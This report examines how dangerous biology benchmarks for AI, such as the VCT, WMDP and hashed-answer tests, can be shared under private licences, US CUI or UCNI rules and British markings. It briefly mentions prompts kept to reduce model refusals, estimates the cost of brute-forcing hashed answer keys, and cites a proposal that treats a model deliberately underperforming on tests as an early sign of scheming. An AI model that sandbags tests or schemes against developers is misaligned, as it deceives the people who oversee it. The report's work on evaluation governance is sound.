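A private organisation can restrict a test with dangerous questions without a CUI category or any other government label. It can license the questions to selected companies, or remove the most dangerous ones and publish the rest. It can also publish the questions with scrambled answers, so that testers can check a model without reading the answer key. The method it chooses affects who can use the test and who can find errors in it.

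### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can troubleshoot practical laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, created the test and describes it in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

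SecureBio left a small part of virology out of the test because it judged the material too hazardous. The remaining questions cover methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research, though some could also help a person cause harm. The answers still merit some protection because the question writers chose problems whose solutions are hard to find online.

SecureBio shares the questions selectively. Its announcement doesn't state who qualifies or on what terms, but licensing appears to be an important route. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), both directors at SecureBio, report in *2025 in Review* that it has licensed evaluations to several leading AI companies. SecureBio has also written biology benchmarks that it does not publish, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

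According to Mueller and Donoughe, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's benchmarks in model reports or risk frameworks. xAI also added safeguards because of the VCT paper, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*.

Smaller developers can also get access to restricted test sets. Reflection AI tested its first open-weight model on text-only VCT questions and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report gives the number of VCT questions as 279, which matches neither the 322 in SecureBio's full test nor the 101 that have no image. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as a newer version of the test, but readers without the questions cannot check.

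Outsiders also cannot check the answer key. In the first published results, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Each reference answer is one that a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Errors in the key could also have lowered the experts' scores. SecureBio noticed a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the key. Outside virologists could help settle these cases, but only if SecureBio showed them the questions.

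Outside review is more important because SecureBio also gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of their training data. If a list closely matched a test, a model trained on the filtered data could score badly on the test and still know dangerous things that neither covered. Mueller and Donoughe do not report such a case, but an outsider would have to see both the list and the test to rule it out.

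### WMDP, a filtered public benchmark

Li, Pan and colleagues released the questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because they thought private tests were holding back research on safeguards. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which anyone can download, had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives a lower count of about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

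To make the questions safer to publish, the writers asked about knowledge that is close to the dangerous knowledge but less harmful. For example, anyone building a cyberweapon has to understand several components, so a question can cover one component without explaining how to combine them. The team then immediately removed any questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped review the set under US export rules.

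The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers trained the models to forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. This suggests that a tester can sometimes publish a safer substitute and still learn roughly what the dangerous questions would have shown. However, the models date from 2023 and are much weaker than today's, and both sets of questions came from the same team in the same format.

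Publication did help research on safeguards. Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also found that the method removed too much, including introductory virology. Two years later, *Distinguishable Deletion* used the same benchmark for a newer method. Comparing methods would be harder if each researcher had to license the test.

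WMDP is less useful for measuring the strongest models. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. A model with a low score probably lacks dangerous knowledge, but Li and colleagues warned that a high score does not prove a model can combine the facts into a working plan.

One part of the project is restricted even though its contents came from published research. To teach models what to forget, Li and colleagues collected the biology papers that their question writers had used. SecureBio distributes this collection through an online form, on which applicants name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to share the files without permission. This precaution is sensible because the selection shows which papers experts consider most relevant to biological weapons, and someone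 could use it to train a model.

### Hashmarks: public questions, hidden answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way for anyone to run a dangerous test without seeing the answers. The method uses a hash function, which turns text into a code that is practically impossible to reverse. Websites use hash functions to avoid storing passwords. When a user logs in, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with a stored code.

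A Hashmark test works as follows:

1. Several experts write questions and answers. Each expert hashes every answer together with its question.
2. The experts send the questions and hashes to an organiser, who never sees a readable answer.
3. The organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can and hash their answers in the same way.
4. The organiser discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
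5. The organiser publishes the remaining questions and hashes.
6. A tester puts a question to a model, hashes the model's answer with the question and looks for a match.

Suppose question 12 on a baker's list is how many grams of rye flour go into the house loaf, and the answer is 137. A toy hash could multiply the answer by itself, add the question number and keep the last three digits. Since 137 × 137 is 18,769 and adding 12 makes 18,781, the baker publishes 781. If a model answers 140, the tester gets 612 and knows the model is wrong, but not what the right answer is. If the model answers 137, the tester gets 781, which matches the published number.

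The toy hash is flawed because an answer of 363 would also produce 781. Real hashes are so long that two answers practically never share one. They also change completely if a single character of the answer changes, so a model that replied "137 grams" instead of "137" would fail.

Hashing the question along with the answer is called salting. It prevents an attacker from hashing many common answers once and then looking for those hashes throughout the test. In the toy version, an answer of 137 to question 13 would produce 782 instead of 781.

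An attacker can still guess answers, so Bricman uses argon2id, a deliberately slow hash function, with settings that limit one processor core of an ordinary computer to about one guess per minute. This would not protect the baker's recipe, because an attacker could try every whole number from 1 to 1,000 in less than 17 hours. A multiple-choice question with four options would take at most four minutes, so one core could recover the whole answer key for a test of 322 such questions, as many as the VCT has, in less than 22 hours. Making the hash slower would also delay honest testers, who would already need more than five hours to check one attempt at each question.

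The method works better when the answer is obscure but exact, such as the standard name of an uncommon chemical. One core would need up to 69 days to find the right name in a list of 100,000, but 64 cores would need just over a day. An AI model could also shorten the list. If the right name were among the model's first 100 guesses, one core would find it within 100 minutes. Bricman accepts that a determined attacker may succeed, and aims only to make the attack too expensive to be attractive.

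Many useful questions do not have an exact answer. Asked why a loaf collapsed, one baker might write that the dough rose for too long and another that it was overproofed. Both would be right, but their hashes would not match, so the organiser would discard the question. The open-ended version of the VCT would have the same problem, and someone might quickly find the answers to the multiple-choice version by guessing. Hashmarks therefore suits tests of specific facts much better than tests of troubleshooting.

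The questions also remain readable, and hiding their answers may make the information look more valuable to people with harmful aims. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions were dangerous, a model could score 90% while failing every dangerous one. Hiding the questions too would be difficult, because testers need to give them to a model.

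The method also does not prove that a reported score is true. A developer could claim that its model did badly when it had done well. An outside expert whose answer doesn't match the key cannot tell from the mismatch whether she or the key is wrong. The organiser's check for agreement between experts reduces the number of wrong answers in the key, but experts can agree on a mistake.

### What companies share with outside evaluators

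Good test questions are of limited use if the evaluator has only a few days with the model and knows little about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three Access Levels (AL) to describe the access a company gives evaluators.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information provided | Time |
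|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the replies and reasoning, including from versions without the usual safeguards | Dangerous topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see how likely it was to choose each word | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
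| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Full test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The three levels are meant to correspond to different standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which leaves the word largely undefined. Evaluators often get much less access; those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, for example, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

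A company's own transcripts can contain dangerous details. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies remove details that are not essential to the results, or give the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. Nondisclosure agreements would forbid evaluators from passing the information on. Companies could also use accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the files needed for the job, and record who opened each file. Evaluators might have to read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises.

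This is close to a private middle tier, and most of it relies on methods that other industries already use. But the levels describe how much an evaluator receives, not what they may do with it afterwards, so two companies offering AL2 could have very different rules on showing a transcript to a colleague.

The proposal also focuses on what companies give to evaluators. But evaluators have to send their questions to the company's servers, and they would have trouble verifying that the company had kept a promise not to read the questions or train on them. Some of the same safeguards could protect the evaluator's material. For example, an evaluator could let company staff read a disputed answer through a temporary account instead of sending them the whole answer key.

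### Tiered access to pathogen data

Biologists have proposed a more detailed system for data that could help train a dangerous AI model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) would sort newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), with stricter controls at each higher level.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main access control |
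|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None, though monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread to new species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Proof of identity |
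| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening of users in advance |

These levels are unrelated to the similarly named biosafety levels for laboratories. They are based on the idea that a model's abilities reflect its training data, which some early evidence supports. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, and the model did poorly on related tasks. When some of the BDL authors trained it further on viruses that infect humans, it improved. This result supports controlling the data, but it also shows how someone who already has the data can undo a developer's precautions. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) raises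 the same concern about data already on the web, which the BDL proposal would not restrict.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary. Some models can use a virus's genetic sequence to predict how well it will reproduce, without the laboratory measurements that put data in the higher levels. If that proves generally true, the levels will need revision.

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would bring their own software, and staff would check the results before anything left the system. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. A similar system could let an outside virologist check the reference answers in an AI test and take away her comments but not the answers. Running the test itself there would be harder, because the model would have to run inside the system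 or receive the questions from it.

Most of the plan would require legislation. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for all scientists, including those in private companies. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review each classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. If Congress did not act, the National Institutes of Health could start with its own grant recipients, though new restrictions on fundamental research might conflict with the 1985 presidential directive.

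The proposed deadlines and appeals respond to problems with existing government controls. NIH committees decide who may use certain human genetic data, and some take months to decide. Researchers have complained that decisions seem arbitrary or are meant to block unpopular lines of study, and appealing is difficult or impossible.

The main worry about the BDL plan is that it could slow urgent research. A related proposal in *Science*, *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), drew a response from the University of Virginia titled *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials recognised the outbreak, but scientists may need to share data in the first few days, before anyone knows how serious it is.

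### Private contracts and legal designation

The main advantage of private arrangements is speed. On its form for the WMDP papers, SecureBio tells applicants to write in if they have received nothing within 24 hours. An official handling an application for limited access to UCNI has 30 days to decide or to say when a decision will come. A private test writer can also begin without finding a legal authority, which is especially useful for biology, where CUI has no obvious category. In the bird flu case, the government spent months looking for a way to share two papers, without success.

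Private groups can also work across borders more easily. SecureBio has a research contract with CAISI and takes part in another for the European Union's AI Office. It can choose reviewers for their knowledge of virology, regardless of citizenship, unless the material falls under export controls.

If SecureBio wrote questions under its CAISI contract and they fell into a CUI category, it might need the agency's permission to use them in Europe. A test writer would therefore be wise to keep questions written for the government separate from its own.

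A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If an employee of a licensed company leaked an answer key, SecureBio could perhaps sue the company, but a stranger who downloaded the key would not have breached any contract. A court can compensate SecureBio for lost licence fees more easily than it can undo the danger to the public. UCNI has a clear advantage because its penalties can apply to people who never signed a contract. Ordinary CUI is not much better than a private agreement, since it also binds outsiders mainly through contracts.

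Private test material also has no common marking. One evaluator might mark a transcript "confidential" and mean that anyone at the licensed company may read it, while another might mean that only the testing team may. Federal agencies had the same problem with "For Official Use Only" before CUI. The Access Levels and Biosecurity Data Levels provide some shared vocabulary, but neither specifies whether the holder of a transcript may forward it.

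An outsider has even less power when a private organisation refuses access. Suppose a virologist suspects that several VCT answers are wrong and asks to see them. SecureBio could refuse without giving a reason, and she would have nobody to appeal to and could not use the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover private organisations. This discretion helps protect dangerous answers, but it also lets the organisation avoid an unwelcome critic.

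A government label would not necessarily help her. The right to challenge a CUI designation is of little use to someone who cannot get the document, and the complaints about NIH show that officials can also decide slowly and without explanation. UCNI at least gives an outsider a way to apply and a deadline for the response.

Private test writers could offer similar protections without waiting for a law. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* calls for transparent and consistent criteria for deciding which users are legitimate. SecureBio and other evaluators could publish such criteria for their tests, promise to answer access requests within a few weeks, and let an independent expert review refusals. The expert should not work for a company that licenses the test, because the company, like the test writer, may prefer to keep the test's faults private.

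## One biology test suite under each set of rules

Suppose a team writes 300 questions to find out whether a chatbot could help a beginner with laboratory work on viruses. Each question has a reference answer and a grading rule. The team also writes a four-page threat description and keeps a file of prompts that reduce refusals. It asks one model every question ten times, which produces 3,000 transcripts, then calculates an average score and writes a two-page summary for the public.

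Three virologists read the reference answers and judge that 270 contain only what a good supervisor would teach a new student. The other 30 include a step that is hard to find in print and would help someone trying to cause harm.

Although this suite is imaginary, testers do sort real biology material by danger. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of 542 prompts for checking what a model refuses. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous information, 149 cover dual-use research, which scientists need but others could misuse, and 144 cover harmless biology. SecureBio thinks models should refuse the most dangerous prompts for everyone, answer the dual-use ones only for verified researchers and always answer the harmless ones. A test writer could sort material in a similar way to decide who may read a reference answer.

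### The whole suite under one rule

Publication costs almost nothing, and anyone who spotted a wrong answer could tell the team the same day. But the 30 hazardous answers would be online permanently. Developers' training data might soon include the other 270, and a high score from next year's model would then be weak evidence of its ability.

The team could instead license the suite privately to, say, six AI companies and two universities. It could do this within weeks, but it would have to negotiate storage, copying and onward sharing with each of them, because evaluators have no common security standard. In Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said the risks of giving outside evaluators access to models "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". Sending an evaluator's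 questions to a company creates similar risks.

If a federal agency held the suite as CUI, everyone would follow the same rules, but the agency would first need a category for it. If 12 of the 30 hazardous answers explained how to make something on the export control lists, the Export Controlled category could cover those 12. It would not cover the other 18, which are just as dangerous, or any of the 270 ordinary answers.

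Congress could close that gap with a biological version of the UCNI statute. A trained official would apply a harm test, and all 30 hazardous answers might meet it. The government could then refuse FOIA requests for them and penalise people who had never signed a contract. But the 270 ordinary answers would not meet the test, so the statute would not keep them out of training data.

Classification would give the hazardous answers the strongest protection, but officials might struggle to justify classifying 270 pieces of routine laboratory advice. The three virologists would need clearances, and a Dutch member of the team would probably have to leave. Small developers would also have trouble. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that smaller companies may have fewer resources to get through the government's classified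 cyber tests. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August for a public framework.

Outsiders may also distrust a verdict they cannot check. The Cato Institute warned that secrecy lets people speculate that a company won approval through cronyism or political standing. An opinion column in Semafor defended some secrecy around the cyber framework because early knowledge of a model's offensive abilities could be strategically valuable to the government. That argument is fair for hacking tests but does not apply to this suite, because the United States has renounced biological weapons.

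### The suite in parts

The team would do better to divide the suite. The table assigns each part a treatment based, for now, only on its danger and not on whether current law allows that treatment.

| Part | Treatment that fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Threat description | CUI, with a short version for the public | Testers and contractors need it, but it identifies the steps where beginners fail |
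| Questions | Private agreement, then publication when the team retires the suite | The main danger is that models train on them |
| 270 ordinary answers | Same as the questions | A student would learn the same things |
| 30 hazardous answers | UCNI-style statute | Penalties should reach strangers who spread them, and foreign reviewers need a way to read them |
| Grading rules | Same as the answer each rule belongs to | A rule that awards a point for a particular step gives away the step |
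| Prompting method | CUI | It may work on other models until developers fix the weakness |
| Transcripts | Same as the hazardous answers until a reviewer clears them | A model may write something more dangerous than the reference answer |
| Scores | Publication | An average reveals no technique |
| Public summary | Publication | Outsiders need it to judge the test |

Classification does not apply because the team used no secret facts. If an intelligence agency added a real group's plans to the threat description, that version would probably have to be classified. Hashmarks, the method of publishing scrambled answers, could replace the private agreement only for items with one exact and obscure answer.

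The team should publish average scores, because a list of results for each question could show an attacker exactly where the model outperforms experts. Separate averages for ordinary and hazardous questions would be better than a single average, which could mislead readers. A model that answered all 270 ordinary questions correctly and failed all 30 hazardous ones would have an alarming overall score of 90%.

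For the public summary, the team could follow the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the industry body's advice on reporting biological tests. It recommends that public reports state the research question, the general scientific field and the type of test. Here, the team would disclose that it ran an automated benchmark on troubleshooting in virology, which would tell readers what the score was about without revealing any questions.

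### The same 300 items from different authors

If an agency wrote the suite, it could mark the 12 export-controlled answers as CUI today. The rest of the suite would carry no marking, and anyone could request it under FOIA. Agencies do keep some tests unpublished. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, CAISI compared models partly on PortBench, an internal test of moving command-line tools between programming languages. Not publishing is enough for a coding test, but it is a poor way to protect 18 hazardous answers that several offices and an AI company may need to handle.

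A contractor working for the agency could also produce CUI, but again only the 12 answers would fit a category. The result changes if the customer is foreign. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, hires outside suppliers for this kind of work. In a tender for chemistry tests, AISI asked for questions, grading rubrics and expert scores for comparison. An award notice from its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2024), records that FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation, won a £235,084 contract for biology evaluations. If an American firm wrote the 300 items for AISI, none of them would be CUI, because the firm would not be working for the US government. American export rules could still restrict the 12 answers.

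A company that wrote the suite for itself could publish all 300 items, subject to those same export rules. If it gave CAISI a copy in confidence, CAISI might be able to protect the whole copy as proprietary business information. CAISI would then be protecting 270 harmless answers, while the company could still post the 18 hazardous ones that export rules do not cover. A UCNI-style statute limited to government information would not stop the company from posting them.

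### Counting missing marks

Suppose an agency does have a category for the suite and keeps each item in a separate file. Checks by the Defense Department's own components found that 9% of documents from 2023 lacked the required designation block, while the inspector general's audit that year found 48%. Applying both rates to the suite gives these results:

| Files that need a mark | Missing at 9% | Missing at 48% |
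|---|---|---|
| The 30 hazardous answers | About 3 | About 14 |
| All 300 items | 27 | 144 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 270 | 1,440 |

These numbers are illustrations, not predictions, because both rates come from ordinary Defense Department documents and neither is a reliable average even for that department.

Mistakes also cluster by office, as the 2023 audit found. A single team using one template would probably mark nearly all of its files correctly or nearly all of them incorrectly, so it is unlikely that exactly 27 or 144 of its items would lack a mark.

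The count also depends on how the team stores its work. If all 300 items are in one document, the team has one designation block to get right. If software stamps every file automatically, there may be no missing marks, but if only the 30 hazardous answers qualify for control, the other 270 files will be marked wrongly.

### A proposal to mark AI findings as controlled

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) appears to contain the only published proposal to use CUI for AI evaluation results. Pistillo and Stix both worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Their main idea is to break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", which are early signs that a model is approaching it. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on tests is much closer to scheming against its developers than one that can only reason about how others might affect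 it.

Companies would report each sign to a government AI institute as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The more serious the sign, the more strictly the institute would protect the report, marking it "controlled" or, if necessary, classifying it. At the more sensitive stages, the institute might deal only with company employees who held clearances.

Pistillo and Stix chose the institutes partly because they do not compete with AI companies and, in most countries, do not regulate them. A company should therefore be less afraid that a report will reach a rival or lead to a penalty. This reasoning was more convincing in 2024, before the White House took closer control of CAISI. A company might now wonder who else in government will read its report.

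The proposal would restrict a high score on the 300-item suite more tightly than a low one. The table above treats both the same, because the questions and answers are equally dangerous whether the model passes or fails. The proposal makes more sense for a detailed finding, such as a report that a model can now get a beginner past a particular step, than for an average score.

The legal argument for CUI has little support. Pistillo and Stix cite the 2010 order to show that agencies can mark unclassified information that needs safeguarding, but they do not identify a category or law that would cover capability findings. They also write that their approach would allow agencies to withhold sensitive information from FOIA requesters, but the exemption they cite is for classified information and would not cover a report that was only CUI.

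Their suggestions for sharing across borders are more useful. One is a "tearline", the part of an intelligence report that gives the substance without revealing sources or methods. An American agency could write one stating that a model beat three virologists on 20 of the 30 hazardous questions, and send it to AISI without the questions. NNSA did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs but withheld the secrets behind it.

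They also imagine a "REL TO AISI" marking, which would let cleared staff at AI institutes in several countries read the same report if they needed to. The CUI version of "REL TO" covers listed countries and international organisations, so officials would have to decide whether a group of institutes counts as either.

Nobody appears to have published a critique of the CUI recommendation or proposed a new statutory category for AI evaluations. The nearest proposals deal with other material. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a clearinghouse that would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass important reports to people who could act on them. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to regulate access to pathogen data, which could include the data behind a test question but not the test itself.

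### OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE in Britain

The British government has three classification tiers: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Nearly everything a civil servant writes is OFFICIAL by default. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) defines "-SENSITIVE" as an additional marking for some OFFICIAL information, not a separate tier. It applies to information that the government does not intend to release and that would interest hostile actors, activists or the media.

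This has a big practical advantage over CUI, because whoever writes a document can mark it without finding a law or a category to support the marking. An AISI employee could mark all 300 items on the day she wrote them. She could add "RECIPIENTS ONLY" to limit the hazardous answers to named people, or "EMBARGOED" with a date after which the controls would relax. Readers would not need national security vetting, although government staff and contractors must pass a basic pre-employment check. The Cabinet Office's *Working at OFFICIAL* tells staff to lock up unattended paper copies and to share the information outside their organisation only with people who strictly need it.

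Even so, the marking may be too weak for the 30 hazardous answers. OFFICIAL is for information whose loss would do no more than moderate damage and would threaten life only in exceptional cases. If losing an answer could threaten lives, the right tier may be SECRET, which requires security vetting for regular access. British testers could then face much the same choice as American ones, between a marking that is too light and a classification that excludes useful reviewers.

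The British policy also makes it easier to mark a document because its contents are embarrassing. It requires the "-SENSITIVE" marking when a leak would probably cause moderate damage to an organisation's "work or reputation". A bad test result could meet that standard, whereas the American rules forbid officials to use CUI to avoid embarrassment. Anyone who has the document can challenge the marking with a reasoned argument, but only the organisation that created the document can change its classification. As in the United States, a marking does not by itself justify refusing a freedom of information request.

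Evidence that AISI uses OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE for its tests is indirect. Pistillo and Stix believed that it most likely marked information from AI developers "official-sensitive-commercial", but they cited no document. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* states that AISI keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only some results. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 models but had mainly shared its findings within government and with AI companies. Neither practice shows which marking AISI uses.

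Its contract notices do not settle the question either. The FutureHouse notice mentions no marking, and neither does a notice from DSIT (2025) for a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. The marking does appear on DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), but that is a contract with RAND Europe to monitor AI in critical infrastructure, not to test it. DSIT published the contract with a few details blacked out and left "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE" on its pages, evidently in error, since the marking is for information not intended for release.

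An American agency that sent the suite to AISI should tell the British how it wants the suite protected. If no agreement between the governments covers the material, the Cabinet Office's minimum is the ordinary OFFICIAL standard. Similar labels can also mislead. Australia's federal policy now recognises "OFFICIAL: Sensitive" as a security classification, according to *Handling Protectively Marked Information*, a guide from the information commissioner of the state of Victoria (OVIC).

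### What a new category would need

The US government could probably create a CUI category faster by policy than by statute, but only a statute could add a FOIA exemption and penalties for outsiders. Either way, the category would need six things.

The harm test could borrow from UCNI's adverse effect test. An official would ask whether releasing an item could reasonably be expected to make it significantly more likely that someone would produce or use a biological weapon, given what is already public. That test would cover the 30 hazardous answers and exclude the 270 ordinary ones. If the government also wanted to keep harmless questions out of training data, it should write a separate, lighter rule for tests still in use. Otherwise officials would be tempted to exaggerate the danger of ordinary questions to protect them.

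Someone trained in biology would have to apply that test, and would spend most of the time reading transcripts. At five minutes each, 3,000 transcripts would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. The 300 transcripts from the hazardous questions would take only 25 hours. A sensible office would read those 300 in full, use software to flag alarming passages in the other 2,700, and check a random sample by hand. It would also need a deadline for clearing unread transcripts, or they would stay restricted for years, like the documents stamped "May Contain UCNI".

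Foreign evaluators would need a way to get access that does not depend on citizenship. The agency could approve a Dutch virologist by name, have her sign an agreement and let her read the answers on a secure server. She might also need an export licence for the 12 export-controlled answers. Congress could remove the need for a second application by letting one approval cover both access and export.

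An expiry date is easy to set for the ordinary questions, since their protection can end when the agency retires the suite. The hazardous answers may need protection for longer. Their controls could lapse after five years unless an official reread the answers and gave a written reason for renewal. Reviewing 30 answers would be a small burden on officials.

Appeals should be open to people who have never seen the suite, because holders of a document are often the people who restricted it. A critic could apply for supervised access and get a decision within 30 days, a firmer deadline than UCNI applicants have. If the agency refused, an independent panel that included a virologist could review the decision. A critic who was given access and found a wrong answer should be able to report publicly that the suite contains an error, without publishing the answer.

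Finally, the category would need a ban on hiding bad results that, unlike the bans in the CUI and UCNI rules, doesn't depend on a whistleblower. The new rule could require the agency to publish, by a fixed date, the average scores, the number of items it withheld and the number of faults reviewers found. If reviewers found that 40 of the 300 reference answers were wrong, the public would learn the number and could discount the score, even if most of the answers stayed secret.
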